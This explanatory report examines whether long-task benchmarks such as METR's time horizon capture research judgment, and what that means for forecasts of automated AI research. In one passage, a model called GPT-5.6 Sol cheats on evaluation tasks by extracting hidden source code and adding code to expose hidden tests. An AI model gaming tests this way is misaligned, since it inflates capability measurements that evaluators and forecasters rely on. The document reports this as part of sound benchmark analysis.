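# Whether long-task benchmarks miss research judgment, and what that means for forecasts of automated AI research

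## What research judgment is and why forecasts depend on it

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is the ability to decide which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It differs from implementation, which is writing and debugging code and running experiments that someone has already specified. The distinction applies in any experimental science, but it now has practical consequences in artificial intelligence (AI) because companies use AI systems to do part of the research that produces the next systems.

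How large that part becomes matters a great deal to forecasters. If AI could do all of AI research, each generation of systems might build its successor faster than the last. The resulting rapid, self-sustaining rise in AI capability is usually called an intelligence explosion, or a "software-only" explosion if it happens without more hardware. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers already take the use of AI in leading companies' research as evidence that full automation is on the way. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, found empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation, but found that how much it would speed up AI progress is less well understood.

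Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method that researchers use to compare AI models. Benchmarks of research ability mostly test agents, meaning models that work through many steps, running code and reading the output. An agent's scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and the same model can score differently with a different scaffold. The evaluation group METR has a particularly influential measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled human. A long task can require a lot of judgment or very little.

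### One small project from question to conclusion

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of experiment choice, includes the instructions for a sample project that is not part of the test. In this project, a researcher chooses training data for a language model from a pool of unfiltered web text in nine languages. The pool has about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the researcher may train on only 500 million of them. The model is tiny, with about 33.5 million parameters, and the researcher can change only a few settings in the training program. The score is the model's average error in predicting unseen text, with every language counting equally, so lower is better. The budget is 40 hours on one H100, a graphics chip (GPU) that AI developers use for training.

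The sample project starts after somebody has decided that its question is worth asking. Deciding which question to work on is called problem selection, and it is part of research judgment. The same people could have studied the model's design instead, or doubted that data choices for so small a model would carry over to a large one.

Once the problem is given, the research judgment still needed is experimental judgment, which means designing experiments and interpreting their results. In the published example, the first experiment is deliberately simple. Each language gets an equal share of the budget, about 55.5 million tokens, with no filtering. The Zulu pool holds only 12 million tokens, so the model trains on it between four and five times, while nearly all of the 1.47 billion Chinese tokens go unused. Nobody would expect this selection to win, but the researcher chooses it as a baseline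 for later ones.

In the next step, implementation, a separate coding agent writes the program that assembles the data, launches the training, checks that the finished model loads and reports the error for each language. This can be skilled work, but Jaffe and Sherburn forbid the coding agent to fill significant gaps in the description or to draw conclusions. A second AI model reads each description first and rejects it if the coding agent would have to make research decisions. As a fairly practical test, work counts as implementation if a competent programmer with a complete description should be able to do it without asking what the experiment is for.

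Suppose the report shows a high error for Zulu. The repetition may have done harm, or the pool may be full of spam and mislabelled pages. The high error may also mean nothing, since errors per token are hard to compare between languages. The researcher has to pick an explanation to test and decide whether a small gain in the next run would hold up under a different random shuffle of the documents. Both decisions again require experimental judgment, as does the final conclusion about what makes a good mixture.

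### Why good choices act like extra compute

The training program in this project has ten adjustable settings. Three candidate values for each would give 59,049 combinations, not counting the choice of documents. If each run took an hour, the compute budget would cover forty runs. Proposing an experiment takes almost no compute by comparison, and Jaffe and Sherburn do not count the model's own thinking against the budget, so an agent can propose far more experiments than it can run.

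A rough model shows what follows. Let *C* be the compute budget, *c* the cost of one experiment and *p* the fraction of chosen experiments that yield a useful improvement. The expected number of improvements is then

$$p \times \frac{C}{c}.$$

Doubling *p* has the same effect as doubling *C*. Faster coding changes neither, though it shortens the wait between experiments and may sometimes make a run cheaper. This is a simplification, because in real research each result should change the next choice, which makes judgment matter more.

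Jaffe and Sherburn turn the idea into a measurement called the compute multiplier, which is the experimental compute an expert needs to reach a score divided by the compute a model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 GPU hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2.

Research judgment matters more when experiments take more time and compute. When a run takes seconds, an agent can try thousands of variations and keep whatever scores best, so persistence makes up for poor judgment. Leading AI companies do research at much larger scales, where a bad choice can tie up a lot of hardware. Judgment matters even more in choosing a whole project. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE*, a test of judging research proposals, that a poor initial direction can waste substantial time or resources, however well the project is carried out.

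### How researchers have divided up the work

Forecasters need to know how much of AI research and development (R&D) consists of each kind of work. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) was an early attempt to find out. Owen asked eight researchers about their work and what AI might take over. The full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), sorts the tasks by how easily the participants thought AI could automate them. The third column below applies the split between implementation and judgment to those tasks.

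| Task | Example | Kind of work | View in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Setting a research direction | Mostly problem selection | Harder to automate |
| Detailed planning | Planning experiments, setting priorities | Experimental judgment | Unclear |
| Prototype engineering | Writing code, creating a dataset | Implementation | Easier |
| Performance engineering | Saving compute or memory | Mostly implementation | Unclear |
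| Debugging | Finding the cause of an error | Implementation | Easier |
| Organizing distributed training | Allocating compute, fixing network faults | Mostly implementation | Unclear |
| Monitoring training runs | Checking logs for problems | Implementation | Easier |
| Analyzing results | Deciding whether results confirm a hypothesis | Experimental judgment | Harder |

The participants considered both planning and engineering crucial, along with forming hypotheses, but said engineering took much longer. All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on engineering. Owen showed them two sample tests, which involved swapping a component of a given model for a cheaper variant and fixing a programming error. Six predicted that AI able to pass such tests would automate a substantial part of researchers' hours, and one estimated 60% of their own time. Six also doubted that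 AI would pass them soon.

That doubt has since become harder to defend. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn wrote that agents were approaching the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers on some optimization tasks, and cited the companies' own reports that AI was automating a large amount of their research. Eight interviews could not settle the separate question of whether judgment lags behind engineering, as the participants assumed.

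Hours are also an awkward unit for measuring research work. If AI instantly did half of a researcher's work, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects, and fewer if compute ran short. An hour spent choosing the direction may matter more than a week of coding. The two kinds of work are hard to separate, because unreliable implementation makes results harder to interpret. One participant imagined asking an agent to test a method from a paper, hearing that it had failed, and not knowing whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake.

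Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, gives a much more detailed breakdown. O\*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, but it is too coarse for AI research; one of its entries is simply to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". The three researchers compiled over sixty tasks from the literature and their own brainstorming, and grouped them into six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Run, for example, covers monitoring training runs, maintaining computing clusters and keeping deployed models available to users. Judgment is concentrated roughly in Decide, Design and Analyze, and implementation in Build and Run.

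Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is occasionally convenient. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a human leads the work. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, with a human supervising and approving. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The step from 3 to 4 is the most relevant to judgment, because at 3 the human "still makes calls and stitches things together".

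The ratings are the three researchers' own estimates, which they call quite subjective. They also acknowledge that a list built from human workflows could entirely miss what matters if AI ends up doing research in some other way. They worry about "streetlighting", the habit of extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. The list may be most useful as a check on other evidence, because when a benchmark score rises, readers can use the list to help see which parts of the job the score covers.

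### What benchmarks find easy to score

The sample data project is a fixed-score task, one whose success a program can measure by a metric set in advance. An open-ended task is one in which the agent must itself decide what would count as success or as sufficient evidence. "Find the mixture with the lowest error" is the first kind. "Find out whether small models are any guide to choosing data for large ones" is the second. (Some researchers use "open-ended" more loosely, for any task without a prescribed method; Jaffe and Sherburn use it of tasks that a script scores.)

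*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that benchmarks are most concentrated in machine-learning engineering, where work can be checked against an objective measure. One such benchmark uses 75 past data-science competitions. Novelty has no such measure, so benchmarks of research ideas rely on human ratings, AI judges or overlap with the published literature. Agents may likewise be better at tasks that can be scored objectively. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in 2026, described agents that outperformed human researchers on a well-specified problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They hoped that this would free people for the "vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment".

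Forecasters want these tests to have predictive validity, the degree to which a score predicts performance on the real activity it is meant to represent. Test designers rarely establish it. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and judged that very few offered rigorous evaluations. Even within one test, scores can differ greatly depending on what is counted. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), another survey, cites a scientific-coding benchmark on which a Claude model produced programs that ran 92.2% of the time and succeeded at the task 32.4% of the time.

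Test results are also less reliable when the answers, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. A model trained on a description of a successful experiment can propose that experiment without any judgment. Test designers therefore keep tasks secret, as Jaffe and Sherburn do, or ask about work done after the model was trained.

### Does judgment need its own test?

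Jaffe and Sherburn take their three-part definition of research taste, which covers problems, experiments and conclusions, from Yilin Huang's 2026 position paper, *Why AI R&D Benchmarks Need to Measure Research Judgment Separately*. Like Huang, they argue for measuring taste separately, because tests of a whole project mix it with implementation. If an agent's score on such a test doubles, the agent may be choosing better experiments, or its code may just be crashing less often. The difference matters for forecasts because reducing crashes stops helping once the code works, whereas better choices keep multiplying the value of whatever compute is available. Before *TasteVal*, according to Jaffe and Sherburn, forecasters used expert judgment to set the values for taste in their models.

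Judgment may instead improve along with other capabilities, in which case a general score would be enough to track it. *TasteVal* offers some support for this. Across successive leading models, the compute multiplier rises closely with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark results into one number per model. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the gains may be a by-product of general progress, without direct training for taste. Direct training may also be possible. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) treats taste as a skill that models can learn from the research community's feedback.

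The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any two abilities that improve over the same three years will rise together. The relationship also changed. Before GPT-5.2's release in December 2025, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index, and afterwards with every 4.6. Anyone who inferred judgment from the general score at the old rate after the release would have badly underestimated it.

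*TasteVal* covers only experimental judgment, and problem selection may well behave differently. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls problem selection "categorically different" from problem solving because it requires weighing theoretical importance, feasibility and a field's needs in ways that are hard to specify formally. The paper argues that systems that learn from numerical signals draw research toward problems that provide them. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar split in political economy: the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

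*IdeaTaste* (2026) reached a different conclusion. It gave AI agents the literature of a research area through 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same community published in 2026. The agents fell well short, more in turning research directions into concrete approaches than in finding the directions that people went on to pursue. The two results are hard to reconcile, which may be partly due to how performance was measured. For example, a proposal could be good even if nobody published it in 2026.

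Forecasts of automated AI research depend on whether AI's research judgment improves as fast as its ability to implement ideas. If it does, the trend in task length may predict the date of automation fairly well, even though the trend doesn't measure judgment. If judgment improves more slowly, the trend will give dates that are too early. If judgment has begun to improve faster, as the change of rate in *TasteVal* might suggest, the dates will be too late.

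## METR's time horizon: measuring AI by the length of tasks

The trend in task length comes from a method that METR introduced in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used human working time as a common scale to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. No single benchmark could do this, because models soon reach the top of each one. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, at which the model succeeds half the time. It is not how long an AI can work alone, as many people assume. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, according to METR's periodically updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

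### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research engineering. In a nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix an error in the input files for a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it has to write a script that converts data files from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. In one eight-hour task, it has to write custom code for a graphics chip so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster. Software scores every task.

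METR then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. METR had no human times for 21 of the tasks and used its researchers' estimates instead.

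Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and METR recorded every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, success meant reaching a threshold that represented human performance. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

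Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is the slope, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks lengthen. The fitting procedure chooses the *h* and *β* that best match each model's record. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by *β*.

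Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.7. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the task must be about two doublings shorter than 16 hours. The 80% horizon is therefore about 4 hours. The same formula gives the rest of the curve:

| Human time for the task | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours | 64 hours |
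|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 94% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time, were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of two working days would therefore typically fail about one in five tasks that take half a working day.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed amount, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured ratio is smaller, so success falls off more gradually than the model predicts, probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI.

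METR's data support this explanation. Of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate is therefore partly an average over tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in success rates across the whole suite, partly because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. Among tasks of similar length, other factors determine which ones a model can do, and research judgment could be one of them.

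### How fast the horizon has grown

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Over that period, the longest horizon doubled roughly every seven months (about 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

In January 2026, METR revised the suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, with 73 additions and 15 removals, and more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer. The long-run doubling time did not change, but recent growth looked faster:

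| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 figure for the revised suite uses the original estimates for models from before 2023. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. So the choice of tasks alone can change the apparent speed of progress by about a fifth.

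The unit of measurement may also distort the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time barely made tasks harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizon rose through this easier range between GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour. That can't explain all of the acceleration, because the horizon grew more than fivefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025.

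### The newest models have outgrown the suite

To find the length at which a model's success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. The best models now succeed on most of the suite, so the estimate depends on a small number of very long tasks. The revised suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of them.

The error bars have widened accordingly. In March 2026 Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally and called the benchmark nearly saturated. (The result was still a surprise. Two months earlier, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 had been 24 hours.) In June METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears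 in the last row here:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12 |
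| GPT-5.6 Sol (with cheating as failure) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 8 |

The first five rows are the January estimates. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that pulls fitted values toward a default to keep them from following noise. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. Small modelling choices like this matter more as models come to solve most of the tasks in the suite. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

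GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts cheating. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. If METR counts these attempts as failures, as it normally does, the horizon is 11.3 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a wide interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

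An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot*, argues that a model could gain a much longer horizon by getting the few longest tasks right, through luck or overfitting, and cites Opus 4.5 as an example. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so one extra success raised the success rate in that range by seven percentage points before weighting.

The same critic argues, more fundamentally, that the logistic formula may be largely responsible for the exponential trend. Accuracy on the HCAST tasks alone can predict the trend. Because the formula places tasks on a logarithmic scale, a gain of a few percentage points in accuracy multiplies a model's horizon by some factor, so steady gains in accuracy look like exponential growth. When questioned about the trend's shape, METR replies that an exponential fits the horizons much better than a straight line does. But those horizons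 were calculated with the logistic formula, so the comparison can't settle whether the formula is right. At best, human time gives the formula some independent meaning, since twice as many hours of human work is a real quantity whatever curve is used.

METR has been working on longer tasks and has also begun to rely on other evidence. In November 2026, it called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks (METR, 2026). It based this judgment mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic.

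### Whose hours are they?

The measured length of a task depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of real problems in METR's own software. Contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers did. AI agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would.

METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge. This matters a lot for AI research because the people whose work AI would replace know their code and past experiments well. If the same ratio held across the suite, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of an insider's work. That comparison used few problems, though, so the conversion is only rough.

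By contrast, METR's treatment of failed human attempts lowers the horizons. Only 286 of 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and METR ignored the time people spent on the rest. If someone gives up after eight hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all wrong by about as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

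The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the slope stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, and METR's public data cannot rule this out. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating the growth. Tom Cunningham, also of METR, worries that because most long tasks have only estimated times, a consistent error in the estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

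### Tidy tasks and messy work

The tasks are also much tidier than most research. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that software can rarely score real work, and that real work often involves other people, scarce resources, changing conditions and high standards of reliability. To see how much this mattered, they scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including novelty, scarce resources and an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at about the same rate on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

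*Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, argues that the level of performance is more informative than the rate of improvement. Among tasks that take a person at least a minute, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. METR itself described the messiness factors as capturing differences from hard real-world tasks, so the article argues that this should have been the headline result, though it would have attracted far less attention.

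The models in that comparison date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% is out of date. The disagreement is about whether the level or the slope matters more. Suppose horizons on messy work are always one-eighth as long as on tidy work, a gap of three doublings. At the original pace of one doubling every seven months, messy work would lag by 21 months, and at the pace since 2024, by about nine months. A constant gap of that size would delay automation but not prevent it.

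We can be much less certain that the gap stays constant outside the suite, because even the messier half consists of tasks that METR could specify in advance and score by computer. A research project at an AI company would be messy by most of the criteria Kwa and colleagues mention. It is new, compute is scarce, and nobody has written a program that can tell whether the conclusion is right.

METR has looked more directly at what automatic scoring misses. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark uses automated tests to check solutions to real problems from open-source software projects. In March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions by recent agents that passed these tests, according to METR's *Notes*. The agents couldn't respond to criticism, as a human contributor normally would, so some of the rejected solutions might have needed only another round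 of revision. Maintainers can also reject code for reasons that have little to do with research judgment. But the finding does show that automatic scores can be far too high even for ordinary programming, where tests are relatively good. In other work, METR found that agents' performance fell substantially when it judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm.

A more recent criticism, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), compares horizons on METR's scale with those OpenAI and Google reported for work inside the companies. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using METR's own measurements of these models, so the conversion may account for some of the difference. But conversion error alone is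 unlikely to explain gaps this large, which are far wider than the eightfold gap in the example above.

### The limits that Kwa lists himself

Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first author, thinks that many people read too much into the results. In January 2026 he published a list of limitations in a note for METR. He said he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the last one. He also explained why the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so if a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve may flatten and its 80% horizon may fall. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but the suite has too few tasks to support one.

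Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models interpret images poorly. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The time a task takes a person also does not always predict how hard it is for a model. OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs and found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not correlate with success, and Kwa said he did not know why.

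Kwa also suspects that any automatically scored benchmark tends to overstate AI's abilities. Companies train models by rewarding them for success on tasks that a computer can check, so a benchmark of such tasks resembles the training. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the companies' own training environments, and he thinks that would be hard. Research judgment is difficult for computers to check, so companies may train it less.

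Kwa warns that a 10-hour horizon doesn't mean people can hand every shorter task to the AI. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes are serious or hard to notice. The formula gives the 16-hour model from the earlier example a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, but the curve isn't reliable that far out. Kwa estimates that measuring 99% horizons properly would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double how much work can be automated. The AI may need help half as often, but the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

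Horizons of months or years are hard to define, because most projects of that length involve working with other people, and METR's suite has no tasks in which the agent goes back and forth with a human. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do one independently. The difference is large for research, because managers often supply the judgment through their feedback.

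Kwa still stands by the long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months. METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in individual human times have little effect on the slope. He considers the slope the paper's most important result, and the criticisms of the human times leave it mostly intact. A separate question is whether the same slope applies to work that can't be scored automatically.

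### The judgment that long tasks do require

METR's tasks still require some judgment. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. Its typical example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The agent has to form a hypothesis about the cause, choose a test that could rule it out, and decide when to abandon an approach. These decisions require experimental judgment on a small scale, with the advantage that it is usually clear whether the system works.

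When it introduced the time horizon, METR thought that this kind of work was the main obstacle. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the explanation for the models' failures is that they often had trouble stringing actions together, more than they lacked the skill for any one step. Kwa and colleagues also read through a sample of failed attempts by two models and sorted them by cause:

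| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (1106 version) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The biggest improvement was in recovering from errors. GPT-4 often repeated actions that had already failed, while o1 rarely did. Poor planning accounted for no smaller a share of o1's failures than of GPT-4's, and giving up early accounted for a larger share, although o1's failures came from harder tasks because it succeeded on more of the easy ones. The samples are small and both models are old, but the results suggest that "judgment" on long tasks has several components that need not improve together. Kwa and colleagues also noticed that agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out relevant information,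 and both situations are common in research.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines a long-horizon task as one whose outcome depends on retaining information, keeping track of dependencies or recovering from mistakes over repeated interactions. By that definition, the number of steps can be misleading, because an agent that keeps failing can take 80 operations to do a job that needs 20. In one run, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but the only two that changed anything outside its own workspace were renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Measuring a task by how long it takes a human avoids counting an agent's wasted steps, but it doesn't show how much of that time goes to difficult decisions rather than careful typing.

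*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* reports that almost no features of METR's tasks clearly explained why models do better on some than on others. The exception, barely significant on one measure, was whether a task called only for known approaches. The author suspects that models' uneven abilities are easier to see on tasks outside METR's suite. If so, the lack of clear effects is better evidence that METR's tasks are similar to each other than that judgment doesn't matter.

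The eight-hour trading task requires only some of the judgment that research does. An agent must work out which part of the program is slow, choose what to rewrite and check that the results are still correct. It does not have to decide whether speed is the program's real problem, or whether a 30-fold improvement is worth a day's work, because somebody at METR made those decisions when writing the task. The task also specifies what result is good enough, whereas researchers often have to decide for themselves when they have enough evidence.

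METR has started to test these missing decisions. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a new assessment whose full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. They did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

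Models are nevertheless getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But an evaluation can presumably meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to run. The rating is also much harder to extrapolate than a time horizon, because nobody knows how many doublings separate "clearly below" from "borderline above", or how many more would make the designs useful. Matt Putz, one of the assessment's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

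## Optimization contests: RE-Bench and the NanoGPT speedrun

The small-model training contest that METR relied on to judge Claude Mythos 5.2 is an optimization contest. Each contestant gets a working program, a score and a set of rules, and may try anything the rules allow to improve the score. Success is a matter of degree, so testers can compare people and agents after an hour or after a week. Contestants need judgment about experiments but don't have to choose the problem, and running many experiments that take little time or compute can partly make up for poor judgment.

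### RE-Bench: agents start fast and then stall

*RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024) compared human experts and AI agents in seven research-engineering environments under the same time limits. In one, contestants write faster code for a graphics chip. In another, they use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high.

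*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a similar pattern across many kinds of work. Agents usually either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all, so spending more on them soon stops helping.

The agents in RE-Bench used models from 2024, and agents can now easily beat a day's human work on some tasks of this kind. Clark's *Automating AI Research* reports Anthropic's results on speeding up a program that trains a small language model on a CPU. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic expects a person to need four to eight hours for a fourfold speedup. Agents are less reliable on other training programs. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) gave coding agents four hours on a GPU to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects, and they succeeded only some of the time. A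 harder test is to improve a program that skilled people have already spent years improving.

### The rules and history of the speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan started in 2024, is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. On the main track, the model has 124 million parameters and contestants train it on eight H100 chips until its average error on unseen web text falls to 3.28. They may change the model's design, settings, low-level code and optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch of text). Every record comes with its code, so later contestants can build on it.

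Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, according to METR (2026). Most of the gains were small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 improvements, with rough estimates of 0.5 to 4 seconds saved by each.

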